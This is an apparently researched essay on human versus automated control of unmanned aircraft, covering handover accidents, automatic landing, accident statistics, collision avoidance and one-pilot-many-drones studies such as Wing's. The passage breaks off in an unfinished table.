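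The three crashes fit these categories fairly well, although the investigators don't use them. At Nogales, control switched between consoles instantly, and the fuel valve responded immediately to the new lever. The Orca had overlapping control, because the safety pilot's controller could stop the motors while the remote pilot was still in charge of the flight. The Global Hawk had a gap in control after the mission pilot disconnected and before the landing pilot connected.

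The gap in control seems to have done no harm, as the Global Hawk flew its stored route throughout. The trouble came from what the next crew did when they connected. The FAA still has a reason to object to a gap, since it could be dangerous close to other traffic. But these crashes suggest that it matters more whether the incoming pilot's controls match the aircraft's current state and whether the pilot understands that state.

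Mismatches happen in other handovers too. One of the pilots Hobbs interviewed described a transfer during ground checks, with the aircraft idling and its parking brake on. The incoming station had the brake off and the power at 80%, and the aircraft jumped its chocks. A more serious mismatch occurred in November 2015, after an MQ-9 Reaper's starter-generator failed and the aircraft diverted to another launch and recovery station. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *A failure to calibrate*, the crew there took control without calibrating their equipment for an MQ-9. This put the aircraft into reverse thrust, and it stalled and crashed.

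Hobbs, citing a 2006 study, notes that the risk accumulates because a long flight can involve many transfers. The pilot on the loop in the earlier invented example loses one good flight in 20,000. Suppose that each handover adds a 1 in 50,000 chance of losing the aircraft, and that a long flight has five of them. Handovers then add a loss rate of one flight in 10,000, which triples the harmful intervention rate and moves the break-even failure rate from about 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 3,300. With automation that fails once in 5,000 flights, she now saves 10 aircraft in every 100,000 flights and loses 15, so fewer aircraft would be lost without her.

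### Would better controls have been enough?

People who want to keep a human in command can reasonably blame these crashes on bad controls and point out that airliners had similar problems until designers fixed them. Engineers learned from decades of accidents to make important cockpit levers feel different from one another and to put the main instruments in a standard arrangement. The designers of many control stations for unmanned aircraft ignored those lessons.

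Hobbs describes stations with controls that the pilot can't reach from the seat, unguarded controls that are easy to bump, and pop-up windows that can cover critical displays. Air traffic controllers can ask a pilot to "ident", which highlights the aircraft on the radar screen. This takes one step in a manned aircraft, but the pilot of NASA's Ikhana needed seven, using a trackball and pull-down menus. When Hobbs was writing, there were no human factors standards for non-military control stations in civil airspace. The Nogales station had two of the defects he lists as common: controls with both a critical and a non-critical function, and a single alarm tone with several meanings.

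The control room can contribute to the problem. Because it is on the ground, people can repair its equipment during a flight, and they may have to restart a frozen computer while it is controlling an aircraft. People can also crowd in when something goes wrong. One pilot told Hobbs's team that many people run to the control station because they feel responsible for the aircraft. Hobbs suggested to Marchbank that operators could apply during handovers the airlines' "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans distractions at low altitude. That might not have helped at Nogales, where the pilot needed another person in the room.

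The reply works best for Nogales. If the consoles had blocked the transfer until the levers matched, the pilot would have had to move the lever, however rushed he was. A separate lever for the camera would have been even simpler. Blocking transfers carries a small risk, because a frozen console might misreport its lever positions and keep the pilot from switching to one that works. But a designer could add an override, and the pilot would at least know that something didn't match.

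The same approach works nearly as well for the Coventry crash. The safety pilot needs a way to stop the motors in flight in case the aircraft heads for a crowd, but that command should also release the parachute. Disarming is meant to make an aircraft on the ground safe to approach. The software could ignore a "disarm" setting in flight and still obey an emergency command. Watchkeeper had trouble detecting whether it was on the ground during a bumpy landing, but it should be much easier to detect that an aircraft is cruising at 60 metres.

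The Grand Forks crash is harder to attribute to the pilot's controls. The frozen workstation was certainly a fault in the controls, but the crew was using a different workstation by the time the landing pilot sent the wrong command, and none of the published accounts reports a fault in that one. A clearer display of the planned and actual heights would have helped. Another programmed go-around would have helped too, but that is a change to the automation, not to the pilot's controls. The reposted article also says that the second crew had orders to salvage the flight and continue the mission. If so, people decided to keep flying, and a better screen wouldn't necessarily have changed their decision. The investigators listed "pressing", which means knowingly pushing people or equipment too far, among the human factors in the crash.

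Even where the reply is right, it is a prediction about future aircraft. Until somebody improves them, bad controls are part of the risk of having a human in command, and operators have been slow to improve them. The Coast Guard's engine shutdown came 21 months before the Nogales crash. The maker of the AR5 had seen both engines shut down on the ground six months before Lydd. No aircraft was lost in either earlier incident, and neither warning led to a fix on the aircraft that later crashed.

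Another option is to give the remote pilot fewer controls. At Nogales, a pilot who could only tell the aircraft to continue, hold or return home would have had no fuel lever to set wrongly. The Grand Forks crew had a system close to this, in which they selected routes and altitudes at a workstation, but they still lost the aircraft because they selected an altitude when they should have selected a route.

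## Landing and collision avoidance by machine

Designers can also move a whole task from the pilot to the aircraft. Some military aircraft have landed themselves for years, and engineers are now automating collision avoidance. Both tasks come up often and have clear outcomes, so they should be good tests of whether unmanned aircraft are safer when people do less.

By 2009 the US military seemed to have tested manual against automatic landing without planning to. Air Force pilots landed their Predators by hand, while the Army's Shadow drones landed automatically. In April of that year John Young, the Pentagon's outgoing chief weapons buyer, said publicly that the Air Force was losing aircraft because of its method.

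### Officers with sticks and sergeants without

The Register's *USAF slammed for pranging Predators on manual* (2009) quotes Young complaining that the Air Force hadn't budgeted for automatic landing, even though "we've lost a third of the Predators we've ever bought". He blamed a significant fraction of the losses on the control station or the way pilots used it.

The Air Force also required its pilots to be commissioned officers who had trained on crewed aircraft, while the Army used enlisted specialists who had trained for the job but had never flown one. An Army sergeant told The Register that experience with crewed aircraft was irrelevant. If Young's comparison holds, it is some evidence against the view that a competent human in command makes unmanned aircraft safer, because the Air Force's pilots had more training and more control but lost more aircraft.

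There are good reasons to expect a machine to land an aircraft better than a person. Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, sorts tasks into three kinds, using a scheme from the engineer Jens Rasmussen. Skill-based tasks require continually correcting the difference between what the aircraft is doing and what it should be doing, rule-based tasks require choosing the right procedure, and knowledge-based tasks come up when no procedure quite fits. Keeping an aircraft on its path to the runway is skill-based. A person's muscles respond about half a second after a correction is needed, while an autopilot responds much sooner, doesn't get tired and can land in poor visibility. Cummings writes that aircraft had been landing themselves for years, more precisely and smoothly than people could.

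Her argument applies only when uncertainty is low and the sensors are reliable. Watchkeeper WK006 didn't meet that condition, because its laser altimeters registered cloud as the ground. The condition makes her argument hard to refute with any single crash, since investigators will often find that a sensor was wrong or the situation unusual. Accident rates should be a better test.

### What else differed between the fleets

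It isn't clear what figures Young was using. News outlets reported his remarks differently, and his staff then issued corrections. Route Fifty's *Control systems cited in unmanned aerial vehicle crashes* (2009) gives more specific figures. By then the Air Force had lost 65 of its 195 Predators in serious accidents. Human error accounted for 36% of the accidents, and 15% happened during landing.

If the 15% applies to those 65 losses, about ten Predators crashed while landing. A perfect automatic landing system would have saved those ten, but the Air Force would still have lost 55, or 28% of the fleet instead of 33%. That improvement would have been well worthwhile, but manual landing can't explain most of the losses.

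Young also had no fair comparison for the Predator. Its nearest Army relative, the Sky Warrior, was some years from ready for combat, according to a rebuttal in Air & Space Forces Magazine, which left only the Shadow, a much smaller aircraft, for comparison. The magazine adds that no automatic landing system was available for the Predator at the time, since the Global Hawk's was too heavy, and that commanders wanted as many Predators over Iraq and Afghanistan as they could get.

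The crews' distance from the aircraft also mattered. Army crews stayed in the war zone with their aircraft. The Air Force flew most of each mission from the United States, and the magazine describes the resulting signal delay as a leading contributor to landing mishaps. It reports that the Air Force reduced accidents by moving landing crews into the war zone. Those crews still landed by hand, so part of the problem was the delay rather than the human. But the arrangement required two handovers on every flight, one after take-off and one before landing, which the Army's crews avoided.

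Unlike Army aircraft that landed themselves, the older Hunter relied on an external pilot with a handheld controller, and 47% of its accidents involving human factors happened during landing. This gives some support to Young, although it is stronger evidence about that controller than about landing by hand in general.

Accident rates per flying hour can also mislead, because an aircraft lands once per flight, however long the flight is. Suppose two types of aircraft each crash on one landing in 5,000. If the first type flies for 20 hours at a time, it makes 5,000 landings in 100,000 hours and has one landing accident. If the second flies for 5 hours at a time, it makes 20,000 landings in the same number of hours and has four accidents. Its hourly rate of landing accidents is four times as high, even though both types are equally likely to crash on any given landing.

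Young's comparison is unsound for these reasons, though he may have been right about automatic landing. A fair test would need accident rates per landing for both the Predator and the Sky Warrior (later renamed Gray Eagle), and the Army doesn't seem to have published its figures.

### Accident rates and what they count

The Army's published rate doesn't suggest a good record either. Hobbs gives that rate along with the first and third rows below, and Air Force Times' *Air Force's costliest accidents, maintainer injuries rose in 2023* (2024) gives the other two rows. All rates are per 100,000 flying hours. A Class A mishap is one that kills or permanently and totally disables someone, destroys an aircraft, or costs at least $2.5 million under the current threshold. US fiscal years begin in October.

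| Operator and period | What counts | Unmanned | Crewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Air Force, 2015 (unmanned figure is for MQ-9s) | Aircraft destroyed | 4.0 | 0.41 |
| US Army, published in 2013 | Accidents | 49.3 | 4.4 |
| US Customs and Border Protection MQ-9s, 2006–2010 | Accidents | 53 | – |
| US Air Force, fiscal 2016 | Class A mishaps | 3.58 | – |
| US Air Force, fiscal 2023 | Class A mishaps | 2.91 | 1.18 |

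The Army acknowledged that its units failed to report many accidents with unmanned aircraft, so the true rate was probably higher than 49.3. The border agency flew relatively few hours, so a handful of crashes could produce a rate of 53. Hobbs considers the figures for destroyed aircraft the most reliable for comparisons, because a missing aircraft is hard to leave out of the records or to classify as something else.

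The rows use different measures, so they shouldn't be read as a trend. In 2015 the Air Force destroyed MQ-9s at about ten times the rate of its crewed aircraft, and in 2023 its unmanned aircraft had Class A mishaps at about two and a half times the crewed rate. A crewed jet that needs $2.5 million of repairs and then flies again adds to the crewed Class A rate but not to the rate of destroyed aircraft. Mica Endsley, a specialist in how people keep track of a situation, gave a ratio of six in a talk recorded in the National Academies' *Human-Systems Integration Issues for UASs and Automation Technologies* (2018). The gap has probably narrowed, but it is hard to tell by how much.

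### Did automatic landing make the Reaper safer?

The MQ-9 Reaper is a better test than the Predator and the Shadow, because one service has landed the same type of aircraft both by hand and automatically. Shephard Media's *First auto-landing of MQ-9 Block 5* reports the first automatic landing, in September 2018. Rio Rosado reports in *556th TES successfully launch, land first Creech AFB ATLC test* that operational test pilots tried the system on 26 February 2021. Air Combat Command declared it ready that July.

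The pilot starts a pre-planned profile and monitors it while the aircraft makes the rapid corrections on board. She is therefore on the loop for the landing, and a one-second satellite delay matters much less than it would if she were steering. In the July test, a crew at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada used a satellite link to taxi a Reaper and take off from a base 55.6 miles away. Until then, every landing site had needed its own specialised crew. By 2023, crews at a distant site could do everything from starting the engine to landing, as Munguia describes in *SLR*. The aircraft still needs a human crew for safety, a spokesperson said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9 Pilots Learn To Take Off and Land Via Satellite*.

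Landing this way also removes a handover like the one that led to the Reaper crash of November 2015. With the newer system, the original crew could in principle have kept control to the runway.

There are good reasons to expect fewer accidents with automatic landing, but the published rates don't show a decrease. The rate for fiscal 2023, after the system was ready, was 2.91, the highest since fiscal 2016. That figure covers all the Air Force's unmanned aircraft, and there is no public count of how many Reaper landings that year were automatic, so it isn't evidence that automatic landing did harm.

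Yearly mishap counts are also too small to show whether the new system helps. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Lost $13M Drone in Mediterranean After Propeller Fell Off* reports that the Air Force averaged 7.2 Class A mishaps a year with MQ-9s from fiscal 2015 to 2021, and destroyed nearly 4.6 of the aircraft a year. If 15% of Reaper mishaps happen during landing, as with the Predator, and the new system prevents every one, the yearly average would fall from 7.2 to 6.1. Chance alone easily moves a yearly count of that size by two or three, so we would need more than 40 years of records from before the change, and as many from after it, to be reasonably confident of the difference.

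Counting only landing accidents would be much quicker. At the assumed rate of about 1.1 a year, the chance of having none in three years would be only about 4%. But the Air Force's public MQ-9 mishap data ends with fiscal 2021, the year the system became ready.

Newer totals are encouraging but inconclusive. The Air Force had logged three unmanned Class A mishaps in 2025 by 5 August. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Aviation Mishap Task Force to Examine ‘Concerning’ Rise in Incidents* reports that the service had its fewest Class A mishaps in a decade in 2025, and that its preliminary rate for 2026, up to late May, was the lowest of the decade. Both of these figures combine crewed and unmanned aircraft. Counts of lost aircraft are also hard to interpret, because the 35 or more Reapers that Task & Purpose reports lost in recent years include combat losses.

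Some recent accidents had nothing to do with landing. The Reaper in the Mediterranean lost its propeller, and investigators pointed to a ring with a history of excessive wear. Another Reaper crashed in 2025 on its first mission with a new engine, probably because of a damaged wire in the fuel system, and its crew couldn't save it. Task & Purpose notes that Air Force rules require a test flight after an engine change on most crewed aircraft, but not on Reapers. Requiring one for Reapers too might prevent as many losses as automating another of the pilot's tasks.

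### Human factors in 133 of 221 mishaps

Analysts can't use accident rates to separate the pilot's effect from everything else, so they often look at causes instead. Adams (2005) describes an Air Force study of 221 unmanned aircraft mishaps in the four US services from 1994 to 2003. The researchers found human factors in 133 of them, or 60.2%.

The 60.2% covers more than pilots' errors, because the researchers used a scheme called HFACS that also counts pilots' working conditions, their supervision and decisions higher up in the organisation. One accident can involve several of these and a broken part as well. Other analysts reached shares from 17%, in a 2003 Defense Department report, to 51% elsewhere. Some of that spread may come from studying different accidents, but much of it probably comes from different rules about what to count.

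The 60.2% figure shows that problems with people, and with how organisations prepared and supervised them, were common in those fleets and worth fixing, but not how many of the 133 aircraft would have survived with nobody in control. If an engine fails and the pilot chooses a bad place to land, human factors are present, but the aircraft might have crashed without a pilot anyway. If the pilot shuts down a good engine by mistake, removing the pilot would have saved the aircraft. Only accidents of the second kind count as harmful interventions in the break-even condition, but the 60.2% includes both. Mishap records also leave out the flights that pilots rescued.

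The share of mishaps involving human factors can also rise while flying gets safer. Of the 221 mishaps, 88 had no human factors. If better engines and radios had prevented half of those 88, human factors would have been present in 75% of the remaining 177 mishaps, up from 60%, even though the pilots would have been no worse.

### Staying well clear

Pilots have to watch for and avoid other aircraft. A remote pilot has no window, so she needs a detect-and-avoid system, with sensors that find other aircraft and a display that shows where they are. Hobbs divides the job into two parts. The pilot should stay "well clear" of other traffic, and if that fails, a person or a machine has to prevent a collision.

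The rules let pilots of crewed aircraft judge what "well clear" means, but engineers designing a detect-and-avoid system need numbers. An advisory committee of the US standards body RTCA supplied them in 2016. Away from the airspace around airports, another aircraft is too close only if it is within both 4,000 feet horizontally and 450 feet vertically, so one passing 1,000 feet directly overhead is still well clear. The definition also includes a time threshold, roughly 35 seconds before the two aircraft are closest.

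The time element matters most when aircraft approach each other quickly. At a closing speed of 300 knots, they close a gap of 4,000 feet in about 8 seconds, which leaves a remote pilot very little time to notice, decide and turn. In 35 seconds at the same speed, they close a gap of about 17,700 feet, or more than 5 kilometres.

Besides preventing collisions, the margin keeps unmanned aircraft from worrying the pilots of crewed ones, setting off their collision alarms too often, or giving air traffic controllers extra work.

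### Displays that inform, suggest or direct

Three types of display can help the pilot stay well clear of other traffic. An informative display shows the traffic and leaves the pilot to decide whether and how to manoeuvre. A suggestive display also shows a range of manoeuvres that would keep the aircraft well clear, and perhaps areas to avoid. A directive display recommends a single manoeuvre.

Rorie, Fern and Shively compared these displays for NASA in simulated flights, and Hobbs summarises their results. Pilots responded fastest with directive guidance. In trials that compared the other two displays, pilots with suggestive guidance began their manoeuvres sooner and made smaller ones than pilots with only the traffic picture. Their failures to stay well clear were also fewer and less severe.

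These results make sense because a pilot who sees only the traffic has to work out where both aircraft are going, think of a turn, and check that it won't create another conflict, while software can do the geometry almost immediately. Hobbs reports which display did better but not by how much. The size of the difference matters because, with a margin of about 35 seconds, saving one second would help far less than saving ten.

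Hobbs explains that the fastest display, which gives the pilot a single instruction, didn't become the minimum standard because a directive system would have to meet certification requirements too demanding for a minimum. The requirements are presumably strict because a pilot is likely to follow a single instruction even when it is wrong. Her approval then protects the flight only if she has information the software lacks, such as what a controller has just told her.

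The experiments support giving remote pilots better guidance, but they don't show that an aircraft would do better manoeuvring without its pilot's input, because a person still made the manoeuvre with every display. The pilot may even be well suited to making it, since Hobbs thinks that a remote pilot with a well-designed display will almost certainly know more about nearby traffic than a conventional pilot who relies on the view outside. One drawback is that the remote pilot may then call controllers about aircraft that don't appear on the controllers' screens.

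### Why ACAS Xu may act without the pilot

If the aircraft fail to stay well clear of each other, there may be only seconds left to avoid a collision. Airliners carry a system called TCAS, which detects an approaching aircraft and gives the crew a "resolution advisory", an instruction such as "climb" or "descend". ACAS Xu is a version for unmanned aircraft, designed to work with TCAS. Hobbs expected that aircraft fitted with it would need to be able to follow advisories on their own, because the pilot might be too slow or the control link might be down.

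The US Navy reached the same conclusion for the Triton, a large unmanned surveillance aircraft. In the National Academies' *The Reality of Full Ground-Control Automation* (2018), the Navy's Marcie Langelier explains that avoidance has to be on board and automatic because aircraft approach each other so fast and communication and processing take so long. For example, a satellite link might add a one-second round-trip delay, and the pilot might need three more seconds to read the advisory and respond. Two aircraft closing at 500 knots would get about 3,400 feet closer in that time.

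Langelier was also worried because the Triton leaves controlled airspace and may re-enter it at low altitude. Other pilots and controllers there assume that somebody is continuously controlling every aircraft.

The Navy still wanted people to have some say. Langelier described a function for overriding the aircraft's decisions, and said engineers had to work out when the pilot could use it and how the automation would resume afterwards. She also wanted the pilot to learn of a manoeuvre as soon as possible after it happened. During the manoeuvre, the interface might take some control away from the pilot and grey out information that is normally available.

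A remote pilot who sees her aircraft dive without warning might cancel a manoeuvre that is preventing a collision, much as WK050's pilot cut the engine during a safe go-around. Hiding information from her might prevent this, but the aircraft may be avoiding something that isn't there. Rob Hughes of Northrop Grumman asked at the same workshop how well automation would withstand deliberate disruption. Someone who could feed false traffic data to an aircraft might be able to make it turn, and a pilot who couldn't see why would be slow to help.

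When Langelier spoke, fitting ACAS Xu to the Triton was still a plan. RTCA and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, published performance standards for the system in 2020. As of 2026, there seems to be no public record of how often it has manoeuvred an aircraft in service. The case for letting it act alone therefore rests mainly on timing, and not yet on a safety record. The timing argument is strong when the link is slow or broken.

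### Why these tasks suit a machine

Engineers can define a good landing or enough distance from another aircraft, and measure whether a system achieves it. Landing and collision avoidance also leave little time to act, so a system that waits for a person's approval may lose the aircraft. If an aircraft makes 3,000 automatic landings without a failure or a human rescue, its operator can be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 will fail in similar conditions. A trial of that size is manageable for one task, but nobody can test every situation an aircraft might meet on a whole flight.

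An autopilot can fly the approach to a foggy runway, but someone has to decide whether to try again, wait for the fog to clear or go elsewhere, perhaps with a broken radar and a doubtful forecast. Cummings thinks people and computers should share such decisions. In a talk recorded by the National Academies, she described a small experiment with an Army unmanned aircraft in which supervisory control helped in normal conditions. It could slow people down during a simulated accident, though they did no worse than with manual control.

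Automating the landing also makes the pilot a worse backup, as Bainbridge's argument implies and Endsley warned. A Reaper pilot may be badly out of practice at landing by hand, and at an airfield without a local crew she would have to land over a satellite link, with the delay that contributed to the Predator's landing accidents. Another automatic attempt or a different runway would usually be a better backup than a manual landing.

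## One pilot supervising many drones

An aircraft that lands and avoids traffic by itself needs its remote pilot only occasionally, so one pilot can supervise several. Delivery companies have a strong reason to do this, because paying one pilot per aircraft would add a lot to the price of delivering a bag of groceries. A supervision ratio of 1:N means one pilot for N aircraft. As N grows, the pilot has less time for each aircraft, and a rescue like the one at Lydd becomes less likely. The pilot there was watching a single aircraft when he noticed that its engines had gone quiet.

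### A pilot with two commands

Wing, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, delivers groceries and restaurant meals by drone in parts of the United States. Its aircraft take off from sites called nests, using rotors to climb and hover and a fixed wing to cruise. They hover about 23 feet (7 metres) above the customer's home and lower the box on a tether, according to Yanko Design's *Wing’s Walmart drones are coming to Denver and Seattle* (2026). The larger of the two versions weighs up to 24.3 pounds (11 kg).

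Blanks's *Wing unveils first-of-its-kind Remote Operations Center for drone delivery* gives the company's account of the pilots' work. They sit in offices in Palo Alto, California, and the Dallas-Fort Worth area, and may be handling flights in Virginia or Texas. The software plans each route, the aircraft flies it, and the system checks its own health and responds to problems. The pilots have no joystick or live picture from the aircraft. They watch the weather, other air traffic and the health of the whole system, and answer alerts. If a drone needs to be moved on its charging pad, a local ground worker does it.

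The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver* (2025) for Wing requires the pilot's station to give alerts for degraded performance, an aircraft leaving its programmed boundary, a lost control link, and intrusions. The certificate allows up to 100 aircraft per pilot, but it excludes paid deliveries beyond the pilot's sight, so 100 isn't necessarily the ratio for Wing's ordinary business.

When an alert comes, the pilot has essentially two commands, according to Adams, Sanchez and colleagues in *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (2024), an Oregon State University study of Wing's pilots. "Pause" stops further departures, while aircraft already in the air finish their deliveries and return. "Land now" orders an immediate landing, and pilots very rarely use it.

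A Wing pilot is on the loop for the service as a whole because she can stop it, but she is close to out of the loop for any one flight. If a motor fails, the aircraft has to handle the failure automatically, and it may be on the ground before she has read the alert.

Flytrex, a competitor in the Dallas area, gives its pilots fewer aircraft and more control over each. One pilot, Trevor Wischnewsky, watches up to 10 drones at once, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a profile in MIT Technology Review. The company trains its pilots to take over a drone if necessary. Wischnewsky recalled safely returning a drone when the wind suddenly picked up seconds after take-off. The drone might have coped by itself, but he noticed the trouble within seconds, which is harder to do when watching dozens of drones.

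Some protection doesn't depend on a pilot. Yanko Design reports that Zipline, another competitor, flies a 55-pound (25 kg) aircraft with a parachute. Wing's drones have no parachute, so the company relies on their low weight to limit the harm if one falls.

Wing said in March 2026 that it had completed more than 750,000 deliveries, according to CNA's *Alphabet's Wing to start drone delivery in San Francisco Bay Area*. On 1 March, one of its drones crashed and caught fire on a return flight at Kemah, Texas. Nobody was hurt, and the suspected cause is a power line. If so, a pilot without a camera feed could hardly have prevented the crash.

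A delivery total and one reported crash aren't enough to establish that Kemah was Wing's only loss in 750,000 flights, or that Wing's pilots saved no other flights. If both were true, the company could be 95% confident that its automation loses fewer than one flight in about 158,000, which would be an excellent record for such small aircraft.

### What the A26 project could model

In 2022, researchers had little evidence about how many drones one person could safely supervise. ASSURE's *Establish Pilot Proficiency Requirements* (2022), the final report of A26, an FAA-funded project by three universities, reviewed about 100 papers. Most described simulations of surveillance or search, with groups of two to twenty vehicles. The participants generally had no pilot's certificate, and none of the studies used real aircraft on the kind of mission companies had in mind. Many studies recorded how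 busy participants felt, but very few measured lost aircraft or collisions.

The project team then wrote two detailed scenarios. In one, a supervisor in an office oversees up to 100 identical delivery drones, each making a separate delivery. In the other, up to 11 aircraft of different types work together to light controlled fires along a ridge. The delivery scenario included 38 unexpected events and 10 distractions. The team used the scenarios to build computer models of the supervisor's work.

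The original plan for A26 included a simulation with human participants, but in September 2021 the team dropped it and expanded the modelling. A26's results on the supervisor's limits are therefore model predictions that the team did not test on people.

The delivery scenario also assumes predictable weather, reliable communication, and surroundings that seldom change. Under these conditions, a supervisor has very little to do. The unexpected events presumably break some of these assumptions, but a supervisor's value depends heavily on how often such events happen, which can't be determined from a list of scenarios.

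The ASSURE researchers couldn't tell which aptitudes matter for this work, alone or in combination. They said the FAA would need answers to further questions before it could write substantial rules, and that researchers could use the models to choose which experiments with people to run next.

One result of this line of work is a different way to calculate workload. The modelling program, IMPRINT, normally adds the same amount for each extra aircraft, so 30 drones are 30 times as much work as one. That may suit a pilot who has to manage each aircraft. It doesn't suit a Wing pilot, who scans a map. For her, Adams and colleagues, drawing partly on A26, used

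w = a(1 + r ln n),

where w is the workload, a is the workload of watching one aircraft, n is the number of aircraft, and r sets how fast the workload grows. They chose r = 0.5. By this formula, 30 drones are about 2.7 times as much work as one, and 76 drones about 3.2 times. More than doubling the number adds only 17%.

The formula assumes that the pilot's work is searching a display. Making a decision about an aircraft is a different kind of work, and having other aircraft on the screen doesn't reduce it.

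### Six pilots and 76 drones

Julie Adams, who had led A26, then tested some of these ideas with Wing. Seven Wing pilots took part at one of the company's training sites, but the analysis covers only six because the simulator was set up wrong for the seventh. The pilots used Wing's interface and delivery simulator, with two monitors showing the drones, the weather, a message window and live air traffic over Dallas-Fort Worth.

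Each pilot did two one-hour trials on the same day. In the first trial, three pilots had drones flying from 10 nests and three had drones flying from 24, with about 30 in the air either way. In the second trial, all six had 24 nests and an average of 76 drones. That average was about 90 in the first week of the study and 62 in the second week, and the researchers couldn't find out why.

The hour had six ten-minute parts, always in the same order. Quiet periods alternated with three events: one crewed aircraft coming close, two crewed aircraft coming close, and bad weather. The pilots were supposed to pause departures if a crewed aircraft was below a set height and inside or heading for a circle on the traffic display. The researchers designed both traffic events to need attention but no pause, while the bad weather did require a pause.

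The pilots wore a chest strap, an eye tracker, a microphone and a sensor on each forearm. An algorithm turned the readings into a workload score from 0 to 100, where 20 to 59 is normal and 60 or more is overload. Three times in each part, the researchers asked a question to check the pilot's awareness, such as which nearby aircraft was flying most erratically, or whether the pilot expected to change the system's status soon.

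| Nests | Drones in the air (average) | Workload predicted by the model | Workload measured | Awareness questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 27 | 78 | 28.5 | 92.6% |
| 24 | 31 | 78 | 29.4 | 92.6% |
| 24 | 76 | 92 | 29.2 | 96.3% |

The model predicted overload in every trial, even with the gentler formula, but the measured workload was near the bottom of the normal range and hardly changed with the number of drones. Adams and colleagues conclude that the results "debunk the traditional theory" that more aircraft make a pilot perform worse.

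That conclusion is too strong, because the study had only six pilots and all of them supervised the larger fleet second. By then they knew the procedure and had seen each kind of event, and the researchers credit learning for the better answers. If 76 drones were somewhat harder to supervise than 30, practice could have hidden the difference. A fair comparison would have given half the pilots the larger fleet first.

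The awareness scores are also less impressive than they look. In the quiet periods, any aircraft on the display counted as a correct answer to the first question. The correct answer to the other two was nearly always "no". A pilot who named an aircraft at random and otherwise said "no" would have got at least 14 of the 18 questions right without noticing the bad weather or either traffic event. The pilots averaged about 17, so they were paying attention, but the scale leaves little room to show a decline.

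The study does support the narrower claim that when drones fly themselves and the pilot manages them as a group, having more drones on the screen adds little to the pilot's routine work. A ratio such as 1:30 is therefore a poor measure of how busy the pilot is.

A separate Oregon State University story, *Drones for disaster response*, shows that four aircraft that need instructions can be more work to supervise than 76 that don't. Certified pilots supervised four large aircraft dropping water or retardant on a simulated wildfire. They had to give each aircraft commands, answer a coordinator on the radio and keep clear of other traffic. They managed all four even in complex situations, but did worse when they had to avoid other aircraft, especially when two appeared at once from distant places.

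Neither experiment measured the rescue rate or the harmful intervention rate, which matter most for safety. Adams's team excluded the "land now" command from the Wing trials to keep the task simple, so the pilots never had to decide whether to bring down a drone in flight.

The Wing study was the first of two planned phases. The second was to vary factors that the researchers expected to affect pilots more, such as the size of the area, its geographical variety and how densely the drones fly. As of October 2026, there seems to be no public report on the second phase. The same group has continued its modelling work in a short conference paper, *Workload Modeling for 1:N UAS Delivery Operations* (Mallampati, Bhagat Smith and colleagues, 2025).

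### A change in the wind

The most worrying result of the Wing study was how slowly some pilots responded to a change in the weather. About 52 minutes into each trial, the weather report changed to show conditions in which the pilots should have paused departures for the rest of the day. In the first session, four of the six pilots still hadn't paused them after more than two minutes, and three of those four still hadn't after more than five and a half minutes.

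Their workload was normal, and they had only about 30 drones in the air. The eye-tracking data suggest a simpler reason. Over the whole study, the pilots spent 57% of their recorded looking time on the traffic display and only 4% on the weather. This made sense for most of the hour, because the traffic kept moving while the weather report stayed the same.

Such a delay matters more with a large fleet. Yanko Design, citing Wing, gives an average flight time of five minutes or less. With 30 drones in the air and five-minute flights, about six take off every minute, so a pilot who misses the change for five and a half minutes sends more than 30 drones into wind that is too strong for them. With 76 in the air, it would be more than 80.

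The pilots had some excuse, because the simulation couldn't include Wing's normal weather tools and the researchers instead put a coded airport report on a slide. In the first session, the change from acceptable to excessive wind appeared mainly as "12" becoming "22" in a line of letters and numbers. Nothing on the slide flashed or made a sound, although the researchers had told all but the first two pilots roughly when to expect an update.

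In the second session, only one pilot had failed to act by the last question. By then all the pilots knew a change was likely near the end of the hour, which a pilot on a real shift wouldn't know.

Software could compare the wind with the aircraft's limit and pause departures automatically. It would do this faster than any of the six pilots, and a mistaken pause would only delay deliveries. The pilot could still halt departures for reasons the software doesn't recognise, such as smoke from a fire near a nest, but she would have even less to do in a normal hour.

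### Long quiet shifts

Too little work may be a bigger danger for these pilots than too much. In the trial with 24 nests and about 30 drones, measured workload fell from 34 in the first quiet period to 28 in the second and 25 in the third. With 76 drones, pilots rated their own workload at 18 on average, on a scale that starts at 14.

These trials lasted only an hour, with an event in every other ten-minute period. A real shift is longer and may have no events. Bainbridge's half-hour limit on effective monitoring suggests that pilots' attention would decline, but that limit came from older laboratory work on simpler tasks.

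In *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, Cummings and colleagues (2013) tested conditions closer to a real shift. Participants supervised several simulated unmanned vehicles for four hours, and the system required their input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. They were distracted for almost half the time and found it harder to stay focused on the task as the hours passed. Yet the second-best performer was distracted for nearly a third of the session and scored only 1% below the best. He switched his attention back to the screen often enough to help the automation when necessary.

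A distracted supervisor can do well if the problems can wait until she next looks. A pilot who checks the weather every ten minutes will notice a change five minutes late on average. That delay may be acceptable for slowly falling visibility, but it's too long for a helicopter 30 seconds away. For anything that fast, she needs an alarm or an aircraft that gets out of the way by itself.

Experiments with real deliveries have so far been too small to help. *Human Machine Autonomy in Medical and Humanitarian Logistics* (2025) compared 16 test flights within the pilot's sight with 3 beyond it, which were more automated. The flights ran between hospitals, cancer centres and test ranges in upstate New York, and the same two men, aged 41 and 43, flew all of them.

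On the more automated flights, observers rated the pilots about 5% lower for keeping track of the route and slightly higher for awareness of the situation. With three flights, either difference could easily be due to chance, and the researchers calculated that their tests had little power to detect a real effect. The two groups also flew different routes in different winds. The longest flight lasted 23 minutes, and none took place in bad weather, so the experiment gives no evidence about boredom or emergencies. The researchers call the results preliminary and want more flights.

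### When two drones need help at once

A common objection to having one pilot supervise many drones is that two may need the pilot at once. This risk is easy to calculate if the drones get into trouble independently.

Suppose each of N drones needs help for a fraction f of the time. The chance that none needs help at a given moment is (1 − f)^N. The chance that exactly one does is Nf(1 − f)^(N − 1). Subtracting both from 1 leaves the chance that two or more need help together:

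1 − (1 − f)^N − Nf(1 − f)^(N − 1).

An f of 0.1% means one three-minute problem in every 50 hours of flying. The last column gives the chance that, when one drone needs help, at least one other does too.

| Drones per pilot | Share of time when two or more need help | In 1,000 hours of supervision | Chance that another drone also needs help |
|---|---|---|---|
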